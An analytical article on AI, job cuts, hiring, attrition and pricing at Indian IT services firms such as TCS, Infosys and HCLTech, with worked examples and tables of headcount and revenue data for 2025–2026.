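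The published figures make 40,000 dismissals in that quarter implausible, but they also suggest that TCS pushed out more than 6,000 people. TCS honoured 18,500 job offers in July–September 2025, according to People Matters. If all these people started work that quarter, total departures were the net fall plus the new arrivals:

19,755 + 18,500 = about 38,300

That total is below 40,000 even though it includes all ordinary resignations. TCS reported voluntary attrition of 13.3% a year, which implies about 20,000 resignations a quarter in a workforce of about 603,000. Subtracting those and the roughly 6,000 releases leaves about 12,000 departures unexplained.

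Some of them were dismissals under the performance and bench policies, which Kunnumal said came on top of the programme, though he gave no number. Others may have been resignations that the attrition rate doesn't capture well, because it is a twelve-month average and covers only IT services staff. Ordinary resignations could account for all 12,000 only if voluntary attrition had run at an annual rate of about 21% during the quarter, close to its level in the 2022 hiring boom, but the published rate was falling at the time. The union's president, Harpreet Singh Saluja, similarly argued that declining voluntary attrition was hard to reconcile with routine exits.

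This doesn't prove that TCS coerced anyone. But when the programme ended, People Matters reported that tighter utilisation rules had contributed to voluntary exits across roles. Resigning under that kind of pressure is voluntary only in a limited sense.

Whether a worker resigns or is dismissed also affects what the employer legally owes. The Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 applied when the programme began, and the Industrial Relations Code of 2020 replaced it on 21 November 2025. Under both, an employer that dismisses a worker with at least a year's service for reasons other than misconduct must normally give one month's written notice, or pay instead, and must notify the government. It also owes the worker 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. A worker who resigns voluntarily is not entitled to this compensation. Large factories, mines and plantations also need the government's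 permission before such dismissals, but this rule does not normally apply to software offices.

Many of the people TCS released may have had no claim under these rules either. Both laws exclude employees who work mainly as managers or administrators, as well as supervisors who earn above a low threshold, which was ₹10,000 a month under the old law and is ₹18,000 under the new one. Courts look at what a person does rather than their job title, so a senior engineer who writes code may qualify, while a C5 manager who runs a department probably doesn't. Junior staff on the bench are therefore likely to have the strongest statutory protection, if TCS dismissed them and they didn't sign a resignation letter. It is unclear whether any labour authority has ruled on the allegations against TCS.

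### Cuts at other firms

The Daily Brief reported that Infosys, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra did not dismiss staff on the same scale as TCS. But they did let people go. Jain told Das and Shinde that IT companies had been laying off staff for two or three years and that TCS differed by stating its numbers openly.

HCLTech was more willing than TCS to link dismissals to automation. Its chief executive, C Vijayakumar, told investors in mid-2025 that the company had released "a fair number of people due to productivity improvements", Outlook Business reported. He said that automation was meeting some of the demand for entry-level and less advanced skills, and that retraining took longer than before. So HCLTech's cuts partly affected junior employees, while TCS cut mainly at higher levels.

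In the best-known case at Infosys, the company dismissed hundreds of graduate trainees early in 2025 after they failed internal tests. The graduates alleged that Infosys had made the tests harder, and NITES filed a complaint. Tech Mahindra lost 622 people in April–June 2025, but its finance chief, Rohit Anand, expected to reduce the number of unassigned employees by putting them to work as demand rose.

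Cognizant, an American competitor with a large workforce in India, has announced a restructuring called Project Leap that could exceed the one at TCS. In May, Das (2026) reported in *Cognizant to spend up to $320 million on AI-led restructuring, workforce impacted* that the programme would reduce staff in several regions, shift the company towards AI work and raise productivity and margins. On 11 November, Gupta (2026) reported in *IT layoffs* that Cognizant may cut 12,000 to 15,000 jobs worldwide, most of them in India.

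The budget is large enough to make those numbers plausible. If Cognizant spent the full $320 million on severance, it would have about $21,000 to $27,000 for each person. TCS's charge of ₹1.85 million per person comes to about $21,000 at its average exchange rate for FY26. The comparison is rough, since restructuring budgets often include other costs and severance can cost much more in the US or Europe than in India. Project Leap can't have contributed to Xpheno's count of 24,422, because Cognizant isn't one of the six firms.

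## How AI reduces the staff a contract needs

AI reduces the staff a contract needs by shortening some of its tasks. The IT firm's total headcount then depends on how much new work it wins, and its revenue depends on how much of the saving goes to the client. At TCS, Infosys and HCLTech combined, revenue grew by about 2% in the year to September 2026, while headcount grew by less than 1%. They needed fewer new people than they would have if headcount had grown as fast as revenue, but the difference is small and AI is only one of several possible causes.

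### One contract, from rollout to renewal

Suppose a bank pays an Indian IT firm $6 million a year to maintain and improve its payments software. The firm assigns 100 people, who each cost $30,000 a year, so $3 million remains after staff costs. The firm then gives the team AI tools.

AI tools draft routine code, which an engineer reviews and corrects. They write and run tests that people used to do by hand. In application maintenance, they help find the cause of a fault and propose a fix. They also take over some first-line support, such as answering users' simple questions, and some second-line support, which deals with technical problems the first line couldn't solve.

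| Work | People before | Time AI saves | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 30 | 20% | 24 |
| Manual testing | 20 | 25% | 15 |
| Application maintenance | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| First- and second-line support | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Design, management and client contact | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **15%** | **85** |

The individual savings are invented, but their total of 15% is at the top of the 10–15% range that TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, gave on the company's July 2026 earnings call for the productivity gain from using AI on client work. If 85 people do the work of 100, output per person rises by 17.6%.

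Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital told Business Standard that AI was reducing the need for routine work in maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and the first two lines of support. HCLTech's chief executive, C Vijayakumar, expects better AI models to have their largest effect on software development. In April 2026, he said that even the latest models had very limited ability to fix live systems without a human involved (*HCL Technologies Limited Q4 & Annual FY'26 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026), though that may soon change.

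The saving is harder to measure than the table suggests. The firm and the client need a baseline, such as the hours a typical software change or support request took before the rollout. They also have to allow for changes in the work, because a team can look productive in a month with few faults whatever tools it uses.

Firms often publicise results that don't measure staff time. On the July call, TCS said that 70 AI agents (programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) help run more than 60 infrastructure and application workflows for a retailer. Problems are now fixed 30% faster, and there are 80% fewer incidents. At an insurer, seven agents working alongside human examiners cut claim settlement times by 40%. None of these figures measures the change in team size. Fewer incidents should mean less support work, but a claim can be settled sooner just because it spends less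 time waiting between examiners.

Some clients now ask for a live demonstration before they sign. Nitin Rakesh, who heads the smaller IT firm Mphasis, said requests for proposals were "turning into hackathons", according to Kashish.

### Who keeps the saving

As with any efficiency gain, the firm immediately loses revenue if the bank pays by the hour (here $60,000 a year for each person no longer needed), but keeps the full saving until the contract is renewed if the price is fixed.

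| Situation | People | Revenue | Left after staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | $6.0m | $3.00m |
| After AI, client pays for hours worked | 85 | $5.1m | $2.55m |
| After AI, fixed price until renewal | 85 | $6.0m | $3.45m |
| Renewal at a 10% lower fixed price | 85 | $5.4m | $2.85m |
| Renewal at a 15% lower fixed price | 85 | $5.1m | $2.55m |
| Renewal at a 20% lower fixed price | 85 | $4.8m | $2.25m |

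At renewal, the client can ask for a lower price because competing firms have similar tools. If the bank gets the full 15%, the firm is no better off than if it had billed by the hour. Even a 10% cut leaves it with less profit than it made before AI. Staff costs are only half of the price, so saving 15% of them saves only 7.5% of the price, and any larger discount reduces profit. At TCS, where employee costs were 58% of revenue in FY26, a 15% saving on staff would be worth 8.7% of revenue. (This ignores the cost of the AI tools.)

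Clients seem to get most of the benefit on existing work. Kashish reports that Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said productivity gains would "largely" be passed back to the client. HCLTech has proposed using its AI Force platform to save clients money, and Vijayakumar accepted that this would reduce the company's revenue. On the April call, he estimated that a deal once worth $100 million would now be worth perhaps $80 million. HCLTech had also walked away from deals worth at least $1 billion because they didn't make sense at the prices offered.

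The client may receive its discount before the firm achieves the saving. Krithivasan said that TCS could promise clients gains early in a contract and smooth out the effect over its term. If the example firm gives the 15% discount but still has 95 people on the project in the first year, it has only $2.25 million left after staff costs. Every month it takes to move the other ten people costs money, so promising gains early gives the firm a reason to shrink the team quickly.

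What happens to the 15 people depends mainly on whether the firm has other work for them. If it can bill them to another client at the old rate, they bring in $900,000 a year and cost $450,000, restoring the original $3 million profit after a 15% discount. Krithivasan said clients often respond to savings by giving TCS more work, so total revenue isn't significantly affected. If there is no other work, the firm puts them on the bench or releases them, as HCLTech has said it did with some employees whose skills were hard to place. At 13% attrition, the firm could also cut the 15 positions in a little over a year by not replacing people who leave.

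### From a contract to a whole firm

For a whole firm, a simple approximation links AI to headcount:

headcount growth ≈ growth in work − growth in output per person

If clients order 4% more work and each employee gets 6% more done, the firm needs about 1.9% fewer staff (1.04 ÷ 1.06 − 1). The six firms employ about 1.63 million people, so 1% of their combined workforce is around 16,000 jobs. For that workforce to fall by 24,422, output per person would have to grow only 1.5 percentage points faster than the amount of work.

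AI deflation, the fall in revenue from existing work when clients expect AI savings to lower the price, enters through a second approximation:

revenue growth ≈ growth in work + change in price

The table adds a 3% price cut to the first example and then varies the other assumptions.

| Growth in work | Growth in output per person | Change in price | Headcount | Revenue | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
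| 4% | 6% | 0% | −1.9% | +4.0% | +6.0% |
| 4% | 6% | −3% | −1.9% | +0.9% | +2.8% |
| 8% | 6% | −3% | +1.9% | +4.8% | +2.8% |
| 4% | 2% | −3% | +2.0% | +0.9% | −1.1% |

The price cut takes away most of the revenue growth but doesn't change the number of people needed, because the amount of work is the same. It also makes the productivity gain look smaller, because revenue per employee rises by less than 3% although each person produces 6% more. In the last row, revenue per employee falls. The third row is the outcome TCS describes, in which clients buy so much more that the firm hires despite AI.

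Headcount can also fall well before revenue does. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm needs fewer people once the tools work, but its revenue drops only at renewal.

### How much deflation the firms expect

HCLTech has taken the most explicit position on deflation in the industry, in Kashish's assessment. In April 2026 Vijayakumar divided the market for IT services into three parts:

| Type of service | Share of the market | Expected annual growth |
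|---|---|---|
| Exposed to disruption by AI: application development and support, traditional infrastructure operations, customer support | 40% | −3% to −5% |
| Helped by AI: data, cybersecurity, cloud | 55% | about 10% or more |
| New because of AI: building AI data centres, chip engineering and similar work | 5% | 30% |

He expected the exposed part to shrink eventually to 25% of spending, and the new services to exceed 20% in five years. His growth rates are broadly consistent with the first forecast but not the second. After five years at annual rates of −4%, 10% and 30%, the exposed services would make up 23% of the market and the new ones only 13%. The same rates imply that the whole industry would grow by more than 5% a year, well above the large Indian firms' current growth.

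HCLTech put deflation at 2–3% a year for its own mix of services. If that figure refers to total revenue and the company's exposed work shrinks at the same 3–5%, roughly 60–67% of its sales are exposed, compared with 40% for the industry.

These annual rates are consistent with the much larger discounts on individual deals. If contracts last five years and a fifth of them come up for renewal each year, a 20% cut at renewal lowers revenue by 4% a year. TCS's 10–15% would lower it by 2–3%, before counting revenue from any additional work. The five-year term is an assumption, and with shorter contracts the discounts would lower revenue faster.

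Clients negotiated lower prices at renewal long before generative AI. Rushabh Jain, an analyst at Axis Capital, pointed out on the April call that renewals had already brought cuts of 10–15% over the life of a deal, or about 3–5% a year. Vijayakumar replied that the AI effect came on top of the productivity gains HCLTech normally promised. He added that "very little" of the effect had reached the company's reported numbers and that he expected it to appear from FY27 onwards. By that account, AI deflation can't explain much of the weak revenue growth before April 2026.

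Krithivasan was less worried. When he was asked in July about a forecast that $1 trillion of spending would shrink by almost $300 billion within a few years, he said he saw no such contraction and mentioned that TCS's headcount had just increased. He couldn't say how much of the business had already gone through AI-related repricing. If a large share has yet to come up for renewal, one quarter of rising headcount is weak evidence of what will happen when it does.

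Sanghrajka said that most of Infosys's growth in FY26 came from pricing while volumes were weak, and that AI work commanded better prices. Kashish reconciles this with his other remark by distinguishing new AI projects from existing services. New AI projects are scarce and hard to compare, whereas clients can work out the savings on existing services and get competing offers.

Tech Mahindra is looking for a way to charge that doesn't depend on who does the work. Its chief executive, Mohit Joshi, proposed charging for "service tokens", each covering one step of a process such as paying suppliers' invoices. The client would see the price change as software took over more steps. Wipro has set up a unit to sell services delivered largely as software. If they spread, both approaches would further weaken the link between revenue and headcount.

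### Is AI revenue new revenue?

The firms also report rapidly growing revenue from AI work. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) put TCS's AI revenue at an annual rate of $3.1 billion in July–September 2026, up from $2.6 billion the quarter before. Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026) reported that AI rose from 8.2% to 10.5% of Infosys's revenue. HCLTech's "advanced AI" revenue rose 28.4% to $219 million, according to IANS's *HCLTech Q2 profit rises 21 pc to Rs 5,132 crore* (2026).

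Subtracting these amounts from total revenue shows what happened to everything else:

| Firm | AI revenue, Apr–Jun 2026 | AI revenue, Jul–Sep 2026 | Change in AI revenue | Change in other revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | $650m | $775m | +$125m | about −$85m |
| Infosys | about $415m | about $540m | about +$125m | about −$60m |
| HCLTech | about $170m | $219m | about +$50m | about +$25m |

The last column uses total revenue. The April–June figures come from TCS and from Wright Research's *What happens to Indian IT when AI reprices its core business*. For July–September, the column uses the $3,724 million in Pawar's *HCLTech Q2 FY2027 Earnings* (2026) for HCLTech, and applies the quarterly growth rates in EconoTimes, which exclude currency movements, for TCS and Infosys.

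At TCS and Infosys, revenue that they don't classify as AI fell by more than 1% in one quarter. This fits the argument in an article from HFS Research, which analyses the outsourcing industry, that AI-led work is increasingly replacing traditional outsourcing and adding little to it. But part of the shift may be relabelling. When a client renews an old maintenance contract with AI tools included, the IT firm may start to count it as AI revenue, although the client, the software and most of the team are the same. Definitions also differ between firms, and HCLTech's "advanced AI" is probably a narrower category than those TCS and Infosys use.

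Krithivasan said that many AI projects last only one or two quarters, after which TCS has to win new ones, whereas traditional maintenance brings in revenue year after year. A firm that moves from long contracts to short projects is less certain how many people it will need next year, even if its total revenue does not fall.

### Do revenue and headcount still grow together?

Phil Fersht, the chief executive of HFS Research, said in Business Today's *Is your IT job safe?* (2025) that "the era of one-to-one growth between people and revenue is over". A year later, Gaurav Vasu of UnearthInsight told Business Standard that the relationship between headcount and revenue was "largely still linear". He expected the five largest firms to add fewer than 30,000–40,000 people in FY27, which he described as growth of 3–4%, in line with industry revenue growth of 2–4%.

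Vasu seems to have based his percentages on a workforce of about a million. The five firms employ about 1.54 million, so the forecast of 30,000–40,000 people would be 2–2.6% of their staff, which is still within his range for revenue growth. His own estimate for the first half of the year, 11,000–12,000, is only 0.7–0.8%.

The three largest firms are a better test. The table compares their April–June and July–September quarters of 2026 with the same quarters a year earlier, in US dollars.

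| Firm | Revenue, year to June | Headcount, year to June | Revenue, year to September | Headcount, year to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | +2.7% | −3.1% | about +2.6% | +0.8% |
| Infosys | +2.8% | +1.3% | about +1.3% | +0.2% |
| HCLTech | +2.6% | +0.3% | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Together | +2.7% | −1.2% | about +2.1% | +0.8% |

Revenue for July–September 2025 comes from Quartr's *Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) Q2 25/26 earnings summary* (2025), Infosys (2025) and Quartr's *HCL Technologies (HCLTECH) Q2 25/26 (Media) earnings summary* (2025). The September 2026 revenues are the ones used in the AI comparison above, so the TCS and Infosys figures are estimates.

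Fersht is right that headcount did not grow in proportion to revenue over these periods. In the year to September, the three firms increased their combined revenue by about $1.4 billion at an annual rate. Had revenue per employee stayed the same, they would have needed about 24,000 more people, but they added about 9,000. Revenue per employee rose by 1.3%, from about $56,200 to $56,900. By firm, it was about $51,200 at TCS, $61,800 at Infosys and $64,700 at HCLTech.

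The much wider gap in the year to June comes mostly from TCS, especially from July–September 2025, when its revenue grew by 0.8% excluding currency movements and its headcount fell by 3.2%. AI is unlikely to have raised output per person by 4% in three months. TCS was releasing people it couldn't place on projects, and removing someone who brings in no revenue raises revenue per employee without changing how anyone else works.

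Figures from the period Vasu was discussing support him. Between March and September 2026, the three firms' headcount grew by about 1.9% and their quarterly revenue by about 1.4%. Revenue grew faster than headcount only at Infosys, helped by growth of 1% in April–June (Infosys, 2026). TCS's headcount rose by 2.3% and its revenue by only 0.9%. Its finance chief, Samir Seksaria, said that the company had "invested in a higher bench", so it was hiring ahead of demand, and the extra staff should add to revenue later if that demand arrives.

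Over a longer period, HCLTech most clearly supports Fersht's argument. Its services revenue grew by 4.8% in FY26 and its headcount by 1.7%. In October 2025, when HCLTech (2025) reported annual revenue growth of 4.6%, Vijayakumar spoke of "non-linearity", by which he meant that revenue had grown by 4–5% in the last couple of years while headcount had not. But in the year to September 2026, HCLTech's revenue per employee rose by only about 0.6%, because it hired heavily in the final quarter.

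The link between revenue and headcount has weakened. Over a year, the firms now add well under 1% to headcount for each 1% they add to revenue, whereas ICRA found that revenue per employee stayed at around $50,000 from FY20 to FY24. The firms are still far from growing revenue without adding staff, and a few thousand graduates joining at the end of a quarter can hide the change.

### Why revenue per employee can't isolate AI

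Even a clear rise in revenue per employee wouldn't show that AI caused it, because currency movements can distort the ratio. TCS's revenue for April–June 2026 was 13.9% higher than a year earlier in rupees, but only 3.2% higher excluding currency movements. Revenue per employee rose nearly 18% on the first measure and 6.5% on the second.

Subcontractors also distort revenue per employee, because they do client work but aren't counted as employees. Business Standard quotes Seksaria as saying that TCS had hired more subcontractors to meet short-term needs. If a firm uses 1,000 subcontractors in place of 1,000 employees, its revenue per employee rises even though the work takes as many people as before.

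Prices create the largest uncertainty. The three firms' revenue grew by about 2.1% in the year to September 2026, and their headcount by 0.8%. The two approximations then give very different productivity gains, depending on what happened to prices:

| Assumed change in price | Implied growth in work | Implied growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 0% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| −2.5% | 4.7% | 3.9% |

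The last row uses the midpoint of HCLTech's deflation estimate. If prices fell that much, output per person rose three times as fast as revenue per employee. If Infosys is right that AI work is supporting prices, output per person may have barely risen. The firms don't publish an index of the prices they charge for the same work, so their results can't show how much output per person rose.

### Studies of AI and employment in Indian IT

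The preprint *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) tries to separate the effect of AI from that of general conditions by comparing 13 listed Indian IT firms from FY2010 to FY2025. Each firm has an exposure score based on how much large language models (the type of AI behind ChatGPT) could affect the occupations in its lines of business. The study compares how hiring and productivity changed after 2022 at firms with higher and lower scores.

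In the raw data, annual net hiring at the highly exposed firms fell from 8.3% of the workforce to 3.1%, while at less exposed engineering firms it stayed near 7.7%. In the statistical estimates, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than average grew its workforce about 0.4 percentage points more slowly after 2022 and raised revenue per employee by nearly 8% more, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out zero effect. When only the better-quality data were used, the estimated hiring effect was larger, at about 4 percentage points, and statistically significant. An earlier wave of AI and cloud technology in 2015–16 had no comparable effect on hiring.

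The main problem is that generative AI appeared just as client spending slowed and the firms began to correct their pandemic overhiring. The method removes changes that affect all firms equally, but not a slump that hits routine outsourcing harder than engineering. A sample of 13 firms leaves little scope to test for such a slump. The data also end in March 2025, before the job cuts at TCS and the point when HCLTech expected deflation to reach its accounts.

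*AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey, by the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi. Interviewers questioned 651 respondents in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, 72% of them in person. OpenAI, which sells the kind of technology under study, supported the work, and the idea for it arose in discussions with two of its employees. ICRIER says it accepts no corporate funding that comes with a mandate outside its research agenda. Staff at HCLTech, Infosys and Tech Mahindra advised on the pilot.

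Of the firms ICRIER surveyed, 65% had reduced hiring since introducing AI, 24% had increased it and 11% reported no major change. Reduced hiring doesn't necessarily mean that a firm's workforce shrank. The survey found lower employment mainly among entry-level staff. Mid-level employment rose at 42% of firms and fell at 25%, which is hard to reconcile with Sharma's statement that job losses are concentrated among people with five to twelve years of experience. Differences in the samples may explain this, because only about 14% of ICRIER's respondents worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees, and the survey also covered start-ups and foreign companies' own offices.

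Mishra and colleagues measured productivity by asking each respondent which divisions AI had affected most and how team size and output had changed there. Of the 1,928 divisions named, 731 (38%) had smaller teams and higher output, while 208 (11%) had larger teams and lower output. That gives the widely quoted ratio of 3.5 to 1. However, IANS's *India’s IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition* describes the first group as having "stable or reduced" teams, which could include teams that produced more without any job cuts. Respondents named software development more often than any other division, but its teams shrank less on average than those in marketing, finance or client services.

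The answers also record only the direction of change. A team that lost one person in a hundred counts the same as one that lost half its members, so the ratio can't be converted into output per person. Managers answered from their own knowledge, and there was no comparison group without AI. According to IANS, the researchers say that the slower hiring matches wider post-pandemic trends and "cannot be attributed to AI adoption alone".

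Respondents answered an open question about which roles AI was displacing across the industry. Data entry and clerical work came first with 227 mentions, followed by manual testing (105), entry-level programming (95), customer support (60) and routine IT operations (50). The study gives 32% as the share of respondents who named clerical work, but that is its share of all mentions; 227 is 38% of the roughly 595 usable answers. The answers match Sharma's list of tasks fairly well and suggest that much of the effect may fall on the firms' business-process operations.

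Few respondents expected a sudden contraction. About 44% foresaw no major change in employment, 28% expected to expand and 27% expected to shrink. Mishra and colleagues predict that lower costs will eventually create more jobs than AI removes, as happened with steam power and electricity. They base this prediction on the historical analogy, not the survey, and accept that it may need revising if the use of generative AI expands dramatically.

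## How firms shrink by hiring less

An IT services firm can lose tens of thousands of people without dismissing anyone, because so many employees resign every year. Infosys had 331,991 employees at the end of September 2025, according to Deccan Herald, and its latest attrition rate is 12.7%. If that rate applies to the whole company, about 42,000 people leave in a year, or 3,500 a month, and Infosys has to hire as many to stay the same size. If it hires only 35,000, it ends the year with 7,000 fewer employees.

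### How many vacancies the six firms would have to leave unfilled

The six firms together employ about 1.63 million people. Their published attrition rates mostly fall between 12% and 14%. *IT Services Hiring Demand Jumps 88% In India; Tech Jobs Increase 29%* (Ghosh, 2026) gives a range of 12–16% for the sector. The table shows how much hiring would produce a loss of 24,422 if nobody were dismissed.

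| Attrition | Resignations in a year | Share of leavers not replaced | People the firms still hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 196,000 | 12.5% | 171,000 |
| 13% | 212,000 | 11.5% | 187,000 |
| 14% | 228,000 | 10.7% | 204,000 |
| 16% | 261,000 | 9.4% | 236,000 |

At 13% attrition, the firms could shrink by 24,422 employees by leaving about one vacancy in nine unfilled, or by freezing all hiring for six weeks. Fairly ordinary caution about hiring could therefore explain Xpheno's number. If Xpheno counted only about 814,000 people, as its 3% figure implies, the unfilled share would be nearer to one in four.

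By contrast, published headcounts show that the five largest firms grew by about 6,000 people in the year to September 2026, so for every 100 employees who resigned, roughly 103 joined, including those who came with acquisitions.

Attrition also determines how many replacements a firm needs to hire. For a workforce of 1.63 million, the fall in attrition from about 23% in early 2022 to around 13% means 163,000 fewer replacements a year. Much of the fall in hiring since the boom could therefore have happened even if no firm had wanted to shrink. Lower attrition also slows job cuts that rely on leaving vacancies open.

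### Who leaves when hiring stops

A firm that relies on resignations can't choose who goes. Senior staff rarely leave. The departures in Xpheno's 2025 count of people with more than 15 years' experience came to only about 4% of the pool in twelve months, Rediff (2025) reported, and industry observers thought that employers had pushed some of them out. (The rate would be higher if Xpheno's pool includes people at other companies.)

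Suppose a firm of 10,000 people hires nobody for a year. The attrition rates below are invented, except for the senior rate, which matches Xpheno's 4%.

| Level | Staff at the start | Attrition | Staff a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 5,000 | 16% | 4,200 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 12% | 3,520 |
| Senior | 1,000 | 4% | 960 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **13.2%** | **8,680** |

If a junior employee costs ₹0.5 million a year, a mid-level one ₹1.5 million and a senior one ₹4 million, the 13% fall in the workforce cuts the wage bill by only 10%. The average cost per employee rises by more than 3%. A long hiring freeze makes the workforce more top-heavy, which helps explain why TCS dismissed senior staff while it was still hiring trainees.

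### Graduate hiring from FY22 to FY27

Graduate hiring is the easiest kind to cut, because a firm can decide each year how many people to recruit from campuses. In the FY22 boom, TCS took on about 100,000 graduates and Infosys about 85,000.

| Firm | FY22 | FY24 | FY26 | FY27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | about 100,000 | about 40,000 | about 44,000 | target of 25,000 |
| Infosys | about 85,000 | about 11,900 | target of 20,000 | target of 20,000 |
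| HCLTech | – | about 12,100 | 1,984 in April–June, 1,712 in January–March | 7,192 in April–September |

Infosys's headcount fell by about 26,000 in FY24, without any large programme of dismissals, as it cut graduate hiring from about 50,000 in FY23 to 11,900. That fall is larger than the loss of 24,422 that Xpheno reports for six firms combined.

TCS is making the largest cut this time. Policy Circle compares its FY27 target of 25,000 with earlier intakes of around 40,000 a year. The target is 19,000 below the FY26 intake of 44,000 trainees. If TCS hired that many fewer graduates and changed nothing else, it would end FY27 with 3% fewer employees than it would otherwise have had. The target was still 25,000 in November, when *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reported it alongside Infosys' 20,000. But TCS hired around 10,000 graduates in July–September alone, 40% of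 the year's target, so it may well exceed the target if demand improves.

Quarterly intake is even more erratic. According to IANS, HCLTech took on 1,712 graduates in January–March 2026, 1,056 in the next quarter and 6,136 in the one after that. Its attrition rate barely moved, from 12.5% to 12.8%. Spreading resignations evenly over the year gives a rough idea of its other hiring:

| HCLTech | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
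|---|---|---|
| Estimated resignations | 7,200 | 7,300 |
| Graduates hired | 1,056 | 6,136 |
| Other hires needed to explain the change | about 2,800 | about 7,600 |
| Net change in headcount | −3,292 | +6,450 |

On these numbers, HCLTech replaced a little over half of the people who resigned in April–June. It could have shrunk by 3,292 without dismissing anyone. If it dismissed any staff that quarter, it must also have hired more people than the table shows.

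Firms can also lower headcount temporarily by postponing joining dates, since graduates with offer letters don't count as employees until they start work. About 2,000 engineering graduates to whom Infosys offered jobs in 2022 waited about two years to start, and some of them were among the trainees it dismissed in early 2025 for failing internal tests. An offer is evidently a weak commitment in this industry, so the number of offers is a poor guide to how many people will join.

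Starting pay shows no sign that firms are competing for ordinary graduates. It has stayed at about ₹300,000–350,000 a year, and in February 2023 Wipro asked graduates it had offered ₹650,000 to accept ₹350,000 instead. Five years of 5% inflation would cut a fixed salary's buying power by more than a fifth.

The low pay also means firms save little by hiring fewer graduates. Policy Circle says a new graduate can need up to nine months of training before a client pays for their time. At ₹350,000 a year, nine months' wages come to about ₹260,000. For 25,000 graduates that is ₹6.6 billion, or a quarter of one percent of TCS's FY26 revenue, excluding training costs.

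The greater problem is probably that a firm recruiting a graduate has to guess what clients will want nine months later, whereas it can hire an experienced engineer once it has won a contract. Policy Circle reports that firms now prefer to wait for the contract, and that they are replacing mass campus hiring and long training with selective recruitment for particular skills.

### Which vacancies firms fill

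Firms leave more vacancies unfilled in some jobs than in others. According to Das, demand is falling for routine roles and rising for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering. So when a manual tester resigns, the firm may hire a cloud engineer instead or leave the position empty.

*AI Skills Drive IT Hiring Surge* (Shinde, 2026) quotes Sashi Kumar, who runs the job site Indeed in India, as saying that software development roles that mention AI grew by 138% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. This growth is a little less impressive than it sounds, since an advertisement can mention AI simply because the employer expects every programmer to use an AI coding tool, and the percentage doesn't show how many such jobs there were to begin with.

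Neeti Sharma said that replacement hiring lags behind exits among people with five to twelve years' experience. She gave no count of exits and replacements by years of experience, so her claim appears to rest on what she sees of clients' recruitment at her staffing firm, TeamLease Digital. Recruiters are well placed to notice which roles clients have stopped asking them to fill, but they see only the hiring that passes through recruiters.

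TCS's figures partly support her. It hired about 10,000 graduates in July–September 2026, yet its headcount rose by only 4,258. The rest of its workforce must therefore have shrunk by about 5,700 in three months, so TCS was not replacing all the experienced staff who left with experienced hires. The same calculation for HCLTech shows that the rest of its workforce grew by 314. Neither figure separates out people with five to twelve years' experience.

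The advertised vacancies seem to contradict this. Ghosh reports that Xpheno projects 134,000 technology openings for December 2026, of which 72,000 are at mid-senior level and only 15,000 are for entry-level staff. Yet Gaurav Vasu estimates that new graduates make up most of the five largest firms' net additions.

Both can be true, because most of the experienced people that firms hire replace experienced people who left. HCLTech probably hired about 7,600 people other than graduates in July–September, more than its graduate intake, but nearly all of them replaced people who had resigned. Firms also recruit graduates directly from colleges, and a single campus visit can fill hundreds of posts that are never listed as separate openings.

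A departing mid-level tester may not be able to fill a mid-level vacancy. Employers can be short of experienced cloud engineers while having too many experienced testers.

### Job openings from the June low to December

Xpheno's monthly series on job openings covers far more than the six firms. Shinde explains that it includes start-ups, software companies, the Big Four accounting and consulting firms, global capability centres and technology jobs in other industries. Even its IT services category combines Indian firms with global ones.

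| Month | All technology openings | IT services openings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | about 80,000 |
| December 2025 | about 104,000 | about 41,000 |
| March 2026 | 119,000 | about 46,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 | 43,000 |
| June 2026 | lowest in 28 months | – |
| September 2026 | 117,000 | 57,000 |
| November 2026 | 130,000 | – |
| December 2026 (projected) | 134,000 | 77,000 |

The April figures come from Multibagg AI, and the rest come from Ghosh and Shinde. The December 2025 row and the March figure for IT services are worked backwards from the reported percentage changes.

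Job openings fell 14% from May to June, the largest monthly drop in a year, according to The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026), which linked the drop to conditions in the US. Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026) reported that demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills held up better. Openings then rose for six months in a row, the longest recovery in more than two years.

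Openings hit a 28-month low in June, so there must have been fewer that month than the roughly 104,000 of December 2025. They have therefore grown by 29% over the year and by more than that since June.

The whole annual increase in openings came from IT services firms. Their openings rose by about 36,000, while those at all other employers fell from about 63,000 to 57,000. But the 88% rise in IT services started from a very low base, and the December figure was still slightly below the one for February 2025.

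In September, Xpheno's co-founder Kamal Karanth called the services firms a "sleeping giant waking up" and attributed the rise to pent-up demand after a slow period. If he is right about the cause, some of the increase will fade once firms fill the posts they had put off.

### Why openings can rise while headcount falls

Suppose 1,300 people leave a firm every year. In the first year it advertises and fills 600 jobs, so it shrinks by 700. In the second year it advertises and fills 1,100. Its openings have risen by 83%, but it still shrinks by 200. Openings show how many people a firm wants to hire, but the change in its headcount also depends on how many leave.

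Ghosh reports that nearly two-thirds of current openings are for replacements. If that share also holds for IT services, about 51,000 of the 77,000 openings there would replace staff who have left, and 26,000 would add to the workforce. At 13% attrition, the six firms alone lose around 53,000 people every three months.

The number of openings also depends on how long each takes to fill. A firm that hires 1,000 people a month has about 2,000 openings at any time if each takes two months to fill. If it starts looking for scarcer skills and each takes three months, it will have about 3,000 openings while still hiring 1,000 people a month. The shift towards specialised roles could explain some of the recent increase in openings, although Xpheno's totals aren't enough to confirm this.

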